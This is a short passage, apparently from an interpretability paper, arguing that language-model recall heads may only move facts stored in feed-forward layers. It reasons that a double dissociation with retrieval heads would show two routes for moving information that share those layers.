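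The relevant part may also be larger than a head and include other layers. If feed-forward layers store much of what a model knows, as Wu and colleagues suggest, recall heads might only carry a fact from where it is stored to where the model needs it. Masking them could then stop recall completely but leave the knowledge intact. In that case, a double dissociation between retrieval heads and recall heads would show that the model has two routes for moving information, but both routes might still depend on the same feed-forward layers to interpret the question and produce the answer.
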